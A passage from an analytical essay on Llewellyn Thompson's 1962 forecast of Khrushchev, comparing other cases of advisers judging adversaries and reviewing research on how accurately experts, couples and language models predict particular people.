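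That warning may have frightened Khrushchev more than Kennedy intended. Kennedy had mentioned, as if in passing, that some generals and others were "itching for a fight". Years later, Khrushchev remembered this as a fear that the army might overthrow the president, which Rusk said was never possible. Khrushchev's son said his father took the message partly as an appeal for help. The New York Review of Books suggests that Dobrynin exaggerated what he had heard, but credits his report with producing the settlement.

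The no-invasion pledge cannot explain the decision by itself. On Friday Khrushchev had proposed a settlement based on such a pledge, but on Saturday morning he asked for more instead of waiting for an answer. By Sunday he had Kennedy's formal offer of the pledge, a private promise about the Jupiters and a much greater fear of war. The pledge gave him a way to justify retreating, as Thompson had predicted, but the danger made him willing to use it. Since the sharpest warning and the promise came in the same cable, nobody can measure their effects separately. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, who studied the cable, argue that this combination of threat and concession worked where threats alone might have failed.

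Thompson had also expected the Soviet leaders to ask for more if they saw any American interest in a trade. Khrushchev asked for nothing more on Sunday, though he had been told to answer quickly and had good reason to do so. The United States later increased its own demands by insisting that Soviet light bombers leave Cuba too. Thompson was right that pressure could bring Khrushchev back to his earlier terms. But Kennedy achieved this with a warning, while Thompson had leaned towards attacking an anti-aircraft site. Khrushchev's order to retaliate suggests how dangerous an attack would have been.

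### If Kennedy had not offered the Jupiters

Suppose Kennedy had sent the same letter, and his brother Robert had given Dobrynin the same warning but no promise. Dobrynin would presumably still have asked about Turkey. Robert could have refused to discuss it, and Khrushchev would have learned that the Americans had rejected his public demand outright. Or Robert could have said, as the letter implied, that they could talk about it after Cuba was settled. Khrushchev would have found the second answer much easier to accept, and might have taken it as a hint of what Kennedy actually promised.

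There are good reasons to think Khrushchev would have settled for a pledge not to invade Cuba. He had described a bargain without Turkey on Thursday and hinted at one on Friday. By Sunday he was frightened again and ready to call the pledge a victory. According to his son, he told the Presidium to forget the Turkish missiles. But in the same account, he went on to argue that Kennedy would remove them sooner or later, as Robert Kennedy had just confirmed. So even in the version where he cares least about the Jupiters, he uses the promise to persuade his colleagues.

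Instead of accepting or refusing Kennedy's terms, Khrushchev could have stopped work on the missile sites, Kennedy's most urgent demand, and kept bargaining over Turkey. Kennedy would then have faced his military advisers' timetable for an attack, but he might still have chosen a public trade through U Thant. Historians disagree about how firm the U Thant plan was, and May and Zelikow doubt Rusk's account of it. So even if Thompson was wrong, war would not necessarily have followed.

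There is strong evidence that Khrushchev valued being able to claim he had saved Cuba, and that he could give up a public trade. The evidence that he would have settled that weekend without a promise about the Jupiters is much weaker. A reasonable estimate of the chance that he would have is somewhat better than even, and Malin's notes are too brief to justify much more confidence. This estimate assumes that Robert Kennedy still delivered his warning. Without it, Khrushchev might have seen the situation on Sunday much as he had on Saturday morning, when he thought the Americans would probably not attack and asked them to remove the Jupiters from Turkey.

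## Other advisers who claimed to know an adversary's mind

Thompson's advice on 27 October was a single forecast about one man, so it shows little about how far leaders should trust such advice in general. Five other episodes, from 1962 to 2022, allow a comparison. The table lists John McCone's dissent separately from the American intelligence estimate he disputed.

| Adviser | Claim | Basis | How much the leader relied on it | What happened |
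|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies, September 1962 | Moscow was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba | Past Soviet caution; no direct evidence of missiles | Heavily; Kennedy already thought so | The missiles were arriving that week |
| McCone, August–October 1962 | Moscow might well put missiles there | Expensive anti-aircraft sites that seemed to need something to protect | Little, until October | Right, partly for a wrong reason |
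| Thompson, June 1967 | Moscow had made a military threat over Syria, and might suspect an American plot | The Russian text; knowledge of Soviet alliances | Johnson heard him among several advisers | Israel stopped; Moscow did not intervene |
| Oleg Gordievsky, 1983–85 | Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack | KGB instructions he had seen | Thatcher a good deal, US intelligence very little | The fear was probably real; its depth is disputed |
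| Arab leaders, July 1990 | Saddam Hussein would not invade Kuwait | Saddam's word | Considerably | He invaded within days |
| William Burns, 2021–22 | Putin was seriously preparing to invade Ukraine | Intelligence on troops and plans; talks in Moscow; long experience | Heavily, along with the intelligence | He invaded |

### The September estimate and the man who doubted it

On 19 September 1962 the United States Intelligence Board, which brought together the heads of the intelligence agencies, issued an estimate of the Soviet build-up in Cuba. The analysts thought Moscow was mainly defending Castro against an American attack. They recognised that installing medium- and intermediate-range missiles there would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but judged this unlikely because it would require "a far greater willingness to increase the level of risk" than Moscow had yet displayed.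 Recognisable missile equipment had reached western Cuba a day or two before the estimate was issued, according to *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005).

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), a secret article for the agency's journal. He denied that his analysts had ignored evidence. Observers on the ground had sent in more than a thousand pieces of information over six months, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that might relate to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have given analysts pause, but none had arrived by 19 September. False reports were also common. *Two Witnesses for the Defense*, by Munson and Southard, draws on a year spent reconstructing the Soviet operation and counts more than 200 reports of Soviet missiles in Cuba from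 before January 1962, when no such missiles were there.

Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from Soviet leaders' caution in earlier crises and assumed that Moscow knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent explained the error by saying that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He took some comfort from the outcome because the analysts, unlike Khrushchev, had correctly judged how the United States would react.

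Kent's defence of his analysts' competence is fairly persuasive, but it reveals a serious weakness in their method. A president most needs a warning when an adversary is about to miscalculate, and Kent was saying that his analysts would miss those cases. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a critique in the same CIA journal, objects that they never tested their assumption about what Moscow understood, and that their imagined Soviet leader was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor".

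University of Virginia Press' transcript *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* shows that Bohlen told Kennedy ten days later that Khrushchev was ignorant of American opinion, which contradicted that assumption. If Bohlen was right, fear of the American reaction might not keep missiles out of Cuba, and the estimate lost one of its main supports. Neither Bohlen nor Thompson drew that conclusion.

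After the crisis Kent asked Thompson, Bohlen, Kennan and Foy Kohler, the new ambassador in Moscow, what they had believed in September. In *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Davis quotes Kent's note that they were "honorable and decent enough" to admit they had believed the estimate. Kennedy would therefore have learned nothing more by asking all four than by asking one. Kent also described how readers who agree with an estimate start to treat it as certain. By "probable" he meant odds of about three to one, but readers soon forgot the one chance in four that he was wrong.

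McCone, the head of the CIA, was an engineer and businessman, not a Soviet specialist. He began warning of missiles on 10 August. When a U-2 photographed anti-aircraft missile sites at the end of that month, he reasoned that Moscow would not pay for such defences unless it had something valuable to hide. By then he was on his honeymoon in France, and he argued his case by cable. On 20 September he cabled an objection to the estimate's central judgement. According to the State Department's summary of the cable, he thought a missile base would give Moscow such a strong bargaining position elsewhere that its leaders "might take unexpected risks" to get one.

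McCone listed all these warnings in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, three days after Khrushchev backed down, when he had every reason to present them favorably. But he copied out the cables with their dates, and they support his account. His reasoning was weaker. Holland reports that Soviet commanders installed the anti-aircraft missiles to protect the base from air attack, and at first had no permission to use them against spy planes. Khrushchev wrongly thought camouflage would hide the base. Moscow had also sent the same weapon to other friendly governments, which gave the analysts an innocent explanation for the anti-aircraft sites.

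Kent called McCone's view an intuition and said that unsupported intuition "doesn't make converts". McCone did give reasons, but he was a poor advocate. In August he had proposed staging a fake attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Officials who already thought him too hard-line could easily dismiss his fears about missiles as further hawkishness.

Munson and Southard mention another dissenter, an official they do not name, who challenged the draft estimate on the ground that Khrushchev might be too dazzled by the possible gains to see the risks. Of the arguments made that September about Khrushchev's intentions, this one best fits what he did. It required accepting that he could fool himself, but no inside knowledge of Soviet policy.

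The estimate helped keep U-2 flights over Cuba restricted. On 10 September Rusk and Bundy, worried about losing a plane, had limited the flights to the island's edges and short crossings. McCone's deputy could not get the restrictions lifted once the agencies had agreed that missiles were unlikely. McCone returned and argued for full coverage. On 5 October he called missiles more a probability than a possibility, but Bundy still disagreed. The flight that found the missiles took off nine days later, almost a month after photographs might first have shown them.

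### Reading the hotline, June 1967

Thompson had another chance to interpret a Soviet leader during the Six-Day War. He was again ambassador in Moscow but was in Washington when President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, began exchanging messages on the hotline, a teleprinter link the two governments had set up after the missile crisis.

The most alarming message came on Saturday 10 June, while Israeli forces were advancing into Syria. Kosygin wrote that if Israel did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would act independently, and that this could bring a clash with the United States and a "grave catastrophe". The American terminal received the Russian text at 8:52 a.m. and Johnson had a rough translation at 9:05, according to notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

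Thompson first checked the Russian and confirmed that Kosygin had threatened steps "including military". He also noticed that Moscow was much more sensitive about Syria than it had been about Egypt, and he wondered aloud whether the Russians suspected that Washington wanted to bring down the Syrian government. In recollections that a member of Johnson's staff took down in 1968 and the State Department has published, Thompson described the others debating whether Moscow was testing them, in which case too polite an answer might look like backing down.

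Johnson sent a calm reply at 9:30 and also made a military move. Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* gives the account of Richard Helms, by then the head of the CIA. While Johnson was briefly out of the room, McNamara suggested turning the American fleet in the Mediterranean eastward. Thompson and Helms agreed, and Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow. Johnson approved it when he came back. Within hours Israel had accepted a ceasefire and the tension eased.

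Thompson's contribution was valuable but much less ambitious than his 1962 forecast. He established what the message said and suggested what its author might fear, but he did not predict that Kosygin would back down. The outcome does not show whether Kosygin was bluffing, because the fighting stopped before he had to decide whether to carry out his threat. Afterwards, with the crisis safely over, some senior officials wondered whether they should have let the Israelis take Damascus.

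The hotline also caused a small misunderstanding that no expert caught in time. Johnson's first message addressed Kosygin as "Comrade" because the American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts for the proper form of address and copied the answer. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

### A spy's account of Soviet fear

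Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in London, had spied for Britain since the 1970s. From 1981 the KGB ran an operation called RYAN, in which it told its stations abroad to watch for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike, such as lights burning late in government offices. Gordievsky knew what Moscow was asking its officers to look for because he received the instructions.

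In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Gordievsky reported early the next year that the exercise had worried Moscow. A British intelligence assessment of March 1984, which almost certainly drew on his reports, reached "no firm conclusion" but did not rule out that some Soviet officials had mistaken Able Archer for a real threat, according to Unredacted's *British Documents Confirm UK Alerted US to Danger of Able Archer 83* (2013).

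Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, found the assessment disturbing and wanted to discuss approaching the Americans about how to "set at rest Soviet fears", according to her private secretary's letter, 10 Downing Street's *Soviet Union* (1984). 10 Downing Street's *Soviet Concern About a Surprise NATO Attack* (1984) shows that she met ministers and intelligence officials about it on 10 April. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Soviet Concern about a Surprise NATO Attack* (1984) records that she agreed in May to give a British paper to the US government.

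In estimates of May and August 1984, American analysts said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of imminent conflict. The CIA's *The 1983 War Scare* says they continued to "scoff" even after British intelligence smuggled Gordievsky out of the Soviet Union in 1985 and the analysts could question him directly. Many thought the Soviet alarm was propaganda. In 1990 a board of presidential advisers concluded, in a report released by the National Archives, that the intelligence agencies had given too little weight to the possibility that the Soviet fear was real, and that Reagan had therefore received assessments that "understated the risks to the United States".

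Even without Gordievsky's report on the exercise, President Ronald Reagan had already considered that the Soviets might fear an attack. He wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. Months later he was still unsure, and asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just huffing and puffing. The National Security Archive quotes both remarks. Reagan met Gordievsky in 1987, but nobody can tell how far the spy's reports had changed his mind rather than strengthened a suspicion he already had.

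The 1990 board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviet side. It based this partly on Gordievsky and partly on what Soviet forces did at the time, which included raising alert levels and halting air traffic, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. Historians still dispute whether the exercise came anywhere near causing a war, but Gordievsky could be right about the Soviet fear even if it did not.

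Even the Soviet leaders' fear is hard to measure from Gordievsky's evidence. An order to look for signs of attack shows that someone in Moscow took the possibility seriously, but not how likely the leaders thought it was. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues in London doubted that an attack was coming but reported alarming signs anyway, because headquarters had asked for them. The leaders may have been frightened partly by reports that their own instructions had produced.

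Thatcher could act without knowing whether the fear was real, because reassurance might prevent a disaster if it was and carried little risk if it was not. Acting on McCone's view in September 1962 was more dangerous for Kennedy, because it meant sending planes over anti-aircraft missiles.

### Saddam's word and Putin's army

In July 1990 Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, accused Kuwait of ruining Iraq's economy by pumping too much oil, and moved an army towards the border. President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt visited him in Baghdad on 24 July, and afterwards told Washington that Saddam did not intend to attack. King Hussein of Jordan and King Fahd of Saudi Arabia were reassuring too. All three had dealt with Saddam for years, and they thought he was threatening Kuwait to extract money and concessions.

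On 25 July Saddam told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, what he had promised Mubarak, and her cable to Washington includes the conditions. Iraq would do nothing before it had met Kuwait for talks, and nothing afterwards if the Kuwaitis gave it some hope. This was a delayed threat, but as governments passed it on, it came to sound like a promise. Glaspie recommended easing off public criticism of Iraq during the negotiations, and President George H. W. Bush sent Saddam a friendly message on 28 July. The talks broke down on 1 August, and Iraqi troops crossed the border early the next morning.

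Some American analysts had judged the threat better by watching the Iraqi army. On the day Glaspie met Saddam, Charles Allen, the intelligence officer responsible for warning, put the chance of an attack at about 60 per cent. Patrick Lang, the Middle East specialist at the Pentagon's intelligence agency, argued on 30 July that Saddam had moved far more force than a bluff required. But most senior officials preferred the judgement of the Arab leaders, who knew Saddam. Those leaders also wanted to mediate the dispute and keep the Americans out of it, which gave them a reason to believe what he told them.

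William Burns had known Vladimir Putin for years when President Joe Biden sent him to Moscow in early November 2021. Burns, by then head of the CIA, had been ambassador there from 2005 to 2008, and in 2008 he had warned that Ukrainian membership of NATO was "the brightest of all redlines" for the Russian elite. American intelligence had found Russian troops massing near Ukraine and had obtained details of a plan to invade. Burns was to tell the Russians that Washington knew of the plan and to warn them of the consequences of carrying it out.

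Burns spoke to Putin by telephone and came home more worried. He later wrote that Putin and his advisers had seemed unmoved. He said publicly that December that he did not know whether Putin had decided to use force, but would "never underestimate President Putin's risk appetite on Ukraine". Biden acted on this view and the intelligence behind it. His government briefed allies, published some of what it knew and threatened sanctions. Putin still invaded on 24 February 2022.

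Burns is the clearest success among these cases, though he had much more to go on than Thompson did in 1962. Analysts who had never met Putin could have predicted the invasion from the satellite photographs, and some did. Burns's experience probably helped most by making him willing to believe the evidence. French military intelligence also knew about the Russian build-up but wrongly expected Putin not to invade. As the chief of the French defence staff explained that March, it had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Putin had other options. It was right about the cost, and its reasoning was very close to Kent's about Khrushchev.

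American officials understood Putin's intentions well but made a different mistake. They expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within days, as Putin apparently did.

### Was there no Thompson for Vietnam?

McNamara, who was secretary of defence during most of the American escalation in Vietnam, later blamed part of the disaster on a shortage of people like Thompson. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995) he wrote that Kennedy could turn to Thompson, Bohlen and Kennan over Berlin and Cuba, but that nobody senior in Washington knew South-East Asia as those three knew the Soviet Union. He pointed out that the State Department had lost its best China specialists, such as John Paton Davies and John Service, to the anti-communist purges of the early 1950s.

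The purges did real damage. McNamara was also right about personal acquaintance, since no American official had spent five years talking to the leaders in Hanoi. A few intelligence officers had worked with Ho Chi Minh in 1945, but by the mid-1960s Le Duan, whom Washington barely knew, had more influence over the war.

His argument is wrong if it means that nobody could have told him. In August 1963 Paul Kattenburg, a diplomat who had known South Vietnam for a decade, suggested at a meeting that the United States consider leaving honourably. Rusk and McNamara immediately rejected the idea. That October the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that the war was going badly, and the Pentagon responded mainly by complaining that diplomats were commenting on military matters. Leaders tend to accept estimates that "validate their own certainties", in the words of Harold Ford, a historian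 of the CIA's Vietnam analysis whom Holland quotes.

A specialist on Hanoi might have told McNamara what he most needed to know, which was how much punishment its leaders would accept. But the way Kattenburg was treated suggests that an unwelcome answer would have needed someone very senior to argue for it. McNamara wished he had had experts like Kennedy's Soviet specialists, but those specialists had all believed the September estimate and failed to warn Kennedy about the missiles.

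### Why famous cases give no success rate

Advisers of this kind were right in about half of these episodes, but that doesn't show how often they are right in general, because nobody chose the cases at random. Historians remember them because something dramatic happened or nearly did. Kent maintained that his office had correctly judged foreign governments in hundreds of estimates, "many times boldly". Few people write articles about those estimates, and a success rate can't be calculated without them.

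The people who were right also have more reason to write about it. McCone compiled his memorandum within days of being vindicated. An official who had warned of missiles just as firmly in 1961 would have had no reason to write one. There had been more than 200 false reports of missiles, so someone was bound to seem to have predicted the real missiles when they arrived.

Peaceful outcomes also make some advisers look wiser than they are. Suppose that 95 of every 100 international crises end without war. An adviser who always says that the adversary will back down will be right 95 times without knowing anything about any adversary, but he will give no warning in the five crises where one mattered. Kent pointed out that always predicting the worst also does harm, because leaders stop listening or are frightened into a bad decision.

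Leaders also change the outcome by acting on the advice. If Thatcher's and Reagan's reassurances calmed Moscow, they removed the danger that would have proved Gordievsky right. Similarly, the absence of Soviet intervention is not evidence that Kosygin was bluffing if Johnson's fleet deterred him. Judging the advisers fairly would require forecasts written down in advance, including routine ones.

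### What the better readings had in common

In these cases, advisers who knew the adversary personally did not reliably read him better. Burns was right about Putin, but Mubarak knew Saddam and was wrong, and in September 1962 McCone did better than four men who had spent much of their careers on the Soviet Union. General knowledge of the enemy's beliefs is no more reliable. Kent described an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin and staffed it partly with former Communists. The staff produced flawless Marxist answers to Soviet problems, but Kent thought neither Stalin nor Khrushchev would have given those answers "the time of day".

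The source of the evidence mattered more. Gordievsky relied on orders the KGB had written for its own officers, and Burns on an army that Putin was assembling at great expense. Mubarak depended mainly on what Saddam chose to tell him, and Saddam had an obvious reason to keep Washington quiet for another week. This is only a tendency, because adversaries sometimes mean what they say. Kosygin's message may have been sincere, and Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October 1962 reflected what he had told his colleagues.

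The worst errors came from assuming that an adversary was unlikely to make a foolish choice. Kent's analysts, the French in 2022 and perhaps the Arab leaders in 1990 all saw correctly that a move would badly harm the adversary, and concluded that he would not make it. McCone, Burns and the unnamed critic of the September estimate allowed for a leader who wanted something badly enough to misjudge the consequences. This pattern might be an accident, since the cases are few and their outcomes are already known. But policymakers can at least ask an adviser whether his forecast would hold if the adversary were mistaken about how others will respond.

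On 27 October, Thompson expected Khrushchev to recognise that a pledge about Cuba was a good enough bargain and that holding out for more was dangerous. His forecast assumed that Khrushchev understood the Americans, the same kind of assumption that had misled the September analysts. The assumption was safer in October, because Khrushchev had by then watched the United States blockade Cuba and prepare for war.

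## How accurately experts and language models predict particular people

Famous crises cannot show how often advisers read an adversary correctly. Researchers have scored thousands of routine forecasts that people wrote down in advance, but most concern wars, elections or economies, and very few concern one person's next decision. The closest evidence about individuals comes from couples guessing each other's opinions and from AI systems trying to predict people or one another.

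### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, researchers need a probability and a clear outcome. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Thompson had given a 60 per cent chance that Khrushchev would settle. His score would be (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if Khrushchev settled and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if he refused. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Researchers average the scores of many forecasts, because a 60 per cent forecast is compatible with either outcome.

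Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated analyst says "70 per cent" on a hundred occasions, about seventy of the events occur. But a well-calibrated adviser can still be useless. If an adviser gives peace a 95 per cent chance in every crisis and is right 95 times in 100, he is perfectly calibrated and his average Brier score is an excellent 0.0475, yet he never singles out a dangerous crisis. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. The example also shows why comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is misleading, since some sets are much easier than others.

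### Specialists and intelligence analysts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he gathered 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, restates the project's finding that specialists forecasting in their own field struggled to do better than experts from other fields. The specialists also had trouble beating a simple projection of past rates when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock rejects the popular conclusion, repeated in the Journal of Accountancy, that the experts did no better than dart-throwing monkeys.

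If the same was true of Thompson, an intelligent diplomat who had never served in Moscow would have predicted Khrushchev about as well, but would probably have sounded less sure. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins summarises the results as showing that expertise increased confidence more than accuracy. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, while the worse ones applied one big idea to everything. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his main finding was that political experts were seriously overconfident.

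Specialist knowledge does help with some questions. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, which he could fully score only in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. They counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant subject and saw it as central to their profession. This definition did not include personal acquaintance with a leader, which was Thompson's main qualification.

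Government analysts have done much better than Tetlock's experts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two outside experts then judged what had happened.

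The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. Assigning every event the overall rate at which the events occurred would have given a worse score of 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. The analysts' probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too cautious. Calibration improved when Mandel and Barnes adjusted the numbers afterwards, for instance by changing each 75 per cent to 90.

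By one measure, the Canadian forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best of Tetlock's forecasters. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts took more care because they had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. Managers and colleagues also reviewed the forecasts, so the scores reflect the organisation's work more than any individual's. But the two groups answered different questions, and much of the gap could arise if the analysts' questions were easier.

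The Canadian study also left out most of the kinds of statement that Thompson made on 27 October. About 16 per cent of the forecasts had no number because the analyst had used a word like "could" or "might", which is about as precise as Thompson's "still a chance". More importantly, Mandel and Barnes did not score conditional forecasts, which made up 15 per cent of all the judgements in the reports. Thompson made a conditional forecast when he said that Khrushchev might settle for the first terms if Kennedy answered the first letter. An analyst who is good at judging whether a war will start may not be good at judging what a particular letter would achieve.

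In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) converted words such as "likely" into numbers for another 2,013 forecasts, and again found the forecasts very well calibrated but too cautious. But few leaders can look up such a record for their own advisers. Most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

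### Imagining and asking

Thompson's advice depended on seeing the crisis as Khrushchev saw it. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining yourself in another person's place helps you predict what that person thinks or feels. Participants read emotions from faces, separated real smiles from fake ones, judged whether someone was lying, and predicted the preferences of strangers and spouses. About two-thirds of the people surveyed expected imagining the other person's perspective to help, but across all 25 experiments it made participants slightly less accurate.

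The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. The 104 couples had been together for ten years on average. In each couple, one partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 unrelated opinion statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

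| What the predictor did first | Exact answers predicted, out of 20 | Exact answers the predictor claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Used any method they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being the partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking clearly worked, but only for the statements the couple had discussed. On the others, people who had asked did no better than those who had used any method they liked. People in every group thought they had done far better than they had, and the more confident individuals were not reliably more accurate.

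In an earlier experiment in the series, people left to their own methods predicted a romantic partner's or a stranger's opinions of 21 statements on a seven-point scale. Those predicting a partner got 4.6 exactly right and thought they had got 13.4. Those predicting a stranger got 3.4 right and thought they had got 8.3. Random guessing would have produced 3. An exact match is a strict measure, but knowing the person raised the number of answers people thought they had right by about five and the number they did have right by only about one.

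These results suggest that Thompson's years of conversation with Khrushchev helped most on subjects the two had discussed. Khrushchev had talked about Berlin constantly, but never about what he would accept for taking missiles out of Cuba. On that question, the closest substitute for asking him was his letter of 26 October, which everyone in the room could read. Thompson had to reason by analogy, from Khrushchev's pride over Berlin to what he would need in order to retreat over Cuba. The experiment probably understates how well such reasoning works, because it deliberately used statements for which one answer gave no clue to another, whereas a politician's fear of humiliation is likely to affect many of his decisions.

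In another respect, the experiment is too optimistic, because the partners had no reason to lie. Khrushchev had a very good reason to when he chatted with Thompson about fishing boats in July 1962. Eyal and colleagues caution that asking people what they think fails when they do not tell the truth or do not know their own minds. An adviser who has talked with an adversary for years may have collected a lot of information that the adversary wanted him to have, and may be more confident because of it.

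The couples were also predicting fairly settled opinions, which their partners reported minutes later. Khrushchev was making a decision under threat of war, and he changed his terms overnight. Even if Khrushchev had been completely honest with him in July, Thompson could not have learned how frightened Khrushchev would be in October.

### Personal impressions and military counts

Leaders nevertheless rely heavily on personal impressions. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents to see how Britain judged Nazi Germany's long-term intentions in the 1930s, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union's under President Carter and in Reagan's second term. Political leaders paid close attention to what the other side's leaders told them in private, and to their tone of voice, manner and mood. Intelligence organisations inferred intentions mainly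 from weapons and troops.

Analysts sometimes deferred to the leaders' impressions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, recalled that when he briefed the president, he had to remember that Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and he had not. Turner had to accept that Carter might know better, or in his words, "maybe he understood Brezhnev better than we". That concession looks generous given the experiments with couples, because meeting Brezhnev could easily have made Carter more confident without making him more accurate.

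Yarhi-Milo chose not to judge who was right, but her cases show that both methods can fail. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues gave weight to Hitler's private assurances. The British Chiefs of Staff, who counted German forces, estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. By contrast, Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him, correctly, that Soviet aims had changed. Yarhi-Milo concludes that the meetings and Gorbachev's actions together changed Reagan's mind.

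### Language models and world events

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, and they have very quickly become good at forecasting world events. The main test is *ForecastBench* (2024), which asks questions that nobody can answer yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. The models are compared with a group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments.

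In 2024 the expert forecasters beat every model. The Forecasting Research Institute's later update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. They did so slightly early, and in July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The remaining difference between the superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI was so small that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 41 per cent of the time.

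Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters forecast in a single round in 2024, so the institute has to use statistical adjustments to compare them with models that answer newer questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the superforecasters' reputation, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The Copier Line*. On the market questions, forecasters received the current market price, and none of the 527 that ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat it. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. A forecaster could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price, but Kennedy had no market price to consult when predicting what Khrushchev would write next.

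*FutureEval Spring Results* reports that ten professional forecasters beat the best of 173 automated forecasters, most of them from outside Metaculus, in a live contest on that forecasting platform. The automated forecasters competed on 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, and the professionals answered 99 of them. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models search for evidence and give probabilities before each of the tournament's 104 matches, all of which kicked off after the models' training data ended. The models differed in the quality of their decisions, which included a virtual $100 bet on each match, even when their predictions did not differ.

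Tests on past events are less trustworthy because a model may find the answer while searching for evidence. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, discusses a model that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The model beat the crowd only after its developers adjusted its probabilities. They did not adjust the crowd's, and wrongly dated search results may have revealed some answers to the model.

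The best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now close in accuracy on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A model can answer many of these questions well from past trends and published news, without knowing anything about how a particular person thinks.

### Language models and named individuals

Models have made much less progress at predicting individuals. A "digital twin" is a model that is given information about one person and answers questions as that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the people they represented on 164 outcomes. Twins given detailed personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

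The detailed data improved the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers, but the correlation remained modest. The twins' answers also varied less. For most individuals, then, the models largely reproduced what is typical of people of the same age, sex and background. A government trying to predict Khrushchev would already know how a typical Soviet official might behave, and would need to know how Khrushchev differed.

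*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar result when it tested whether models could predict people's personality questionnaire scores from things they had written. The models often had a low average error, but many of their predictions stayed close to what they would have guessed about anyone. Since most people score near the middle on most traits, a model that always guesses the middle can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about anyone unusual. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was the clearest exception, but only on some traits.

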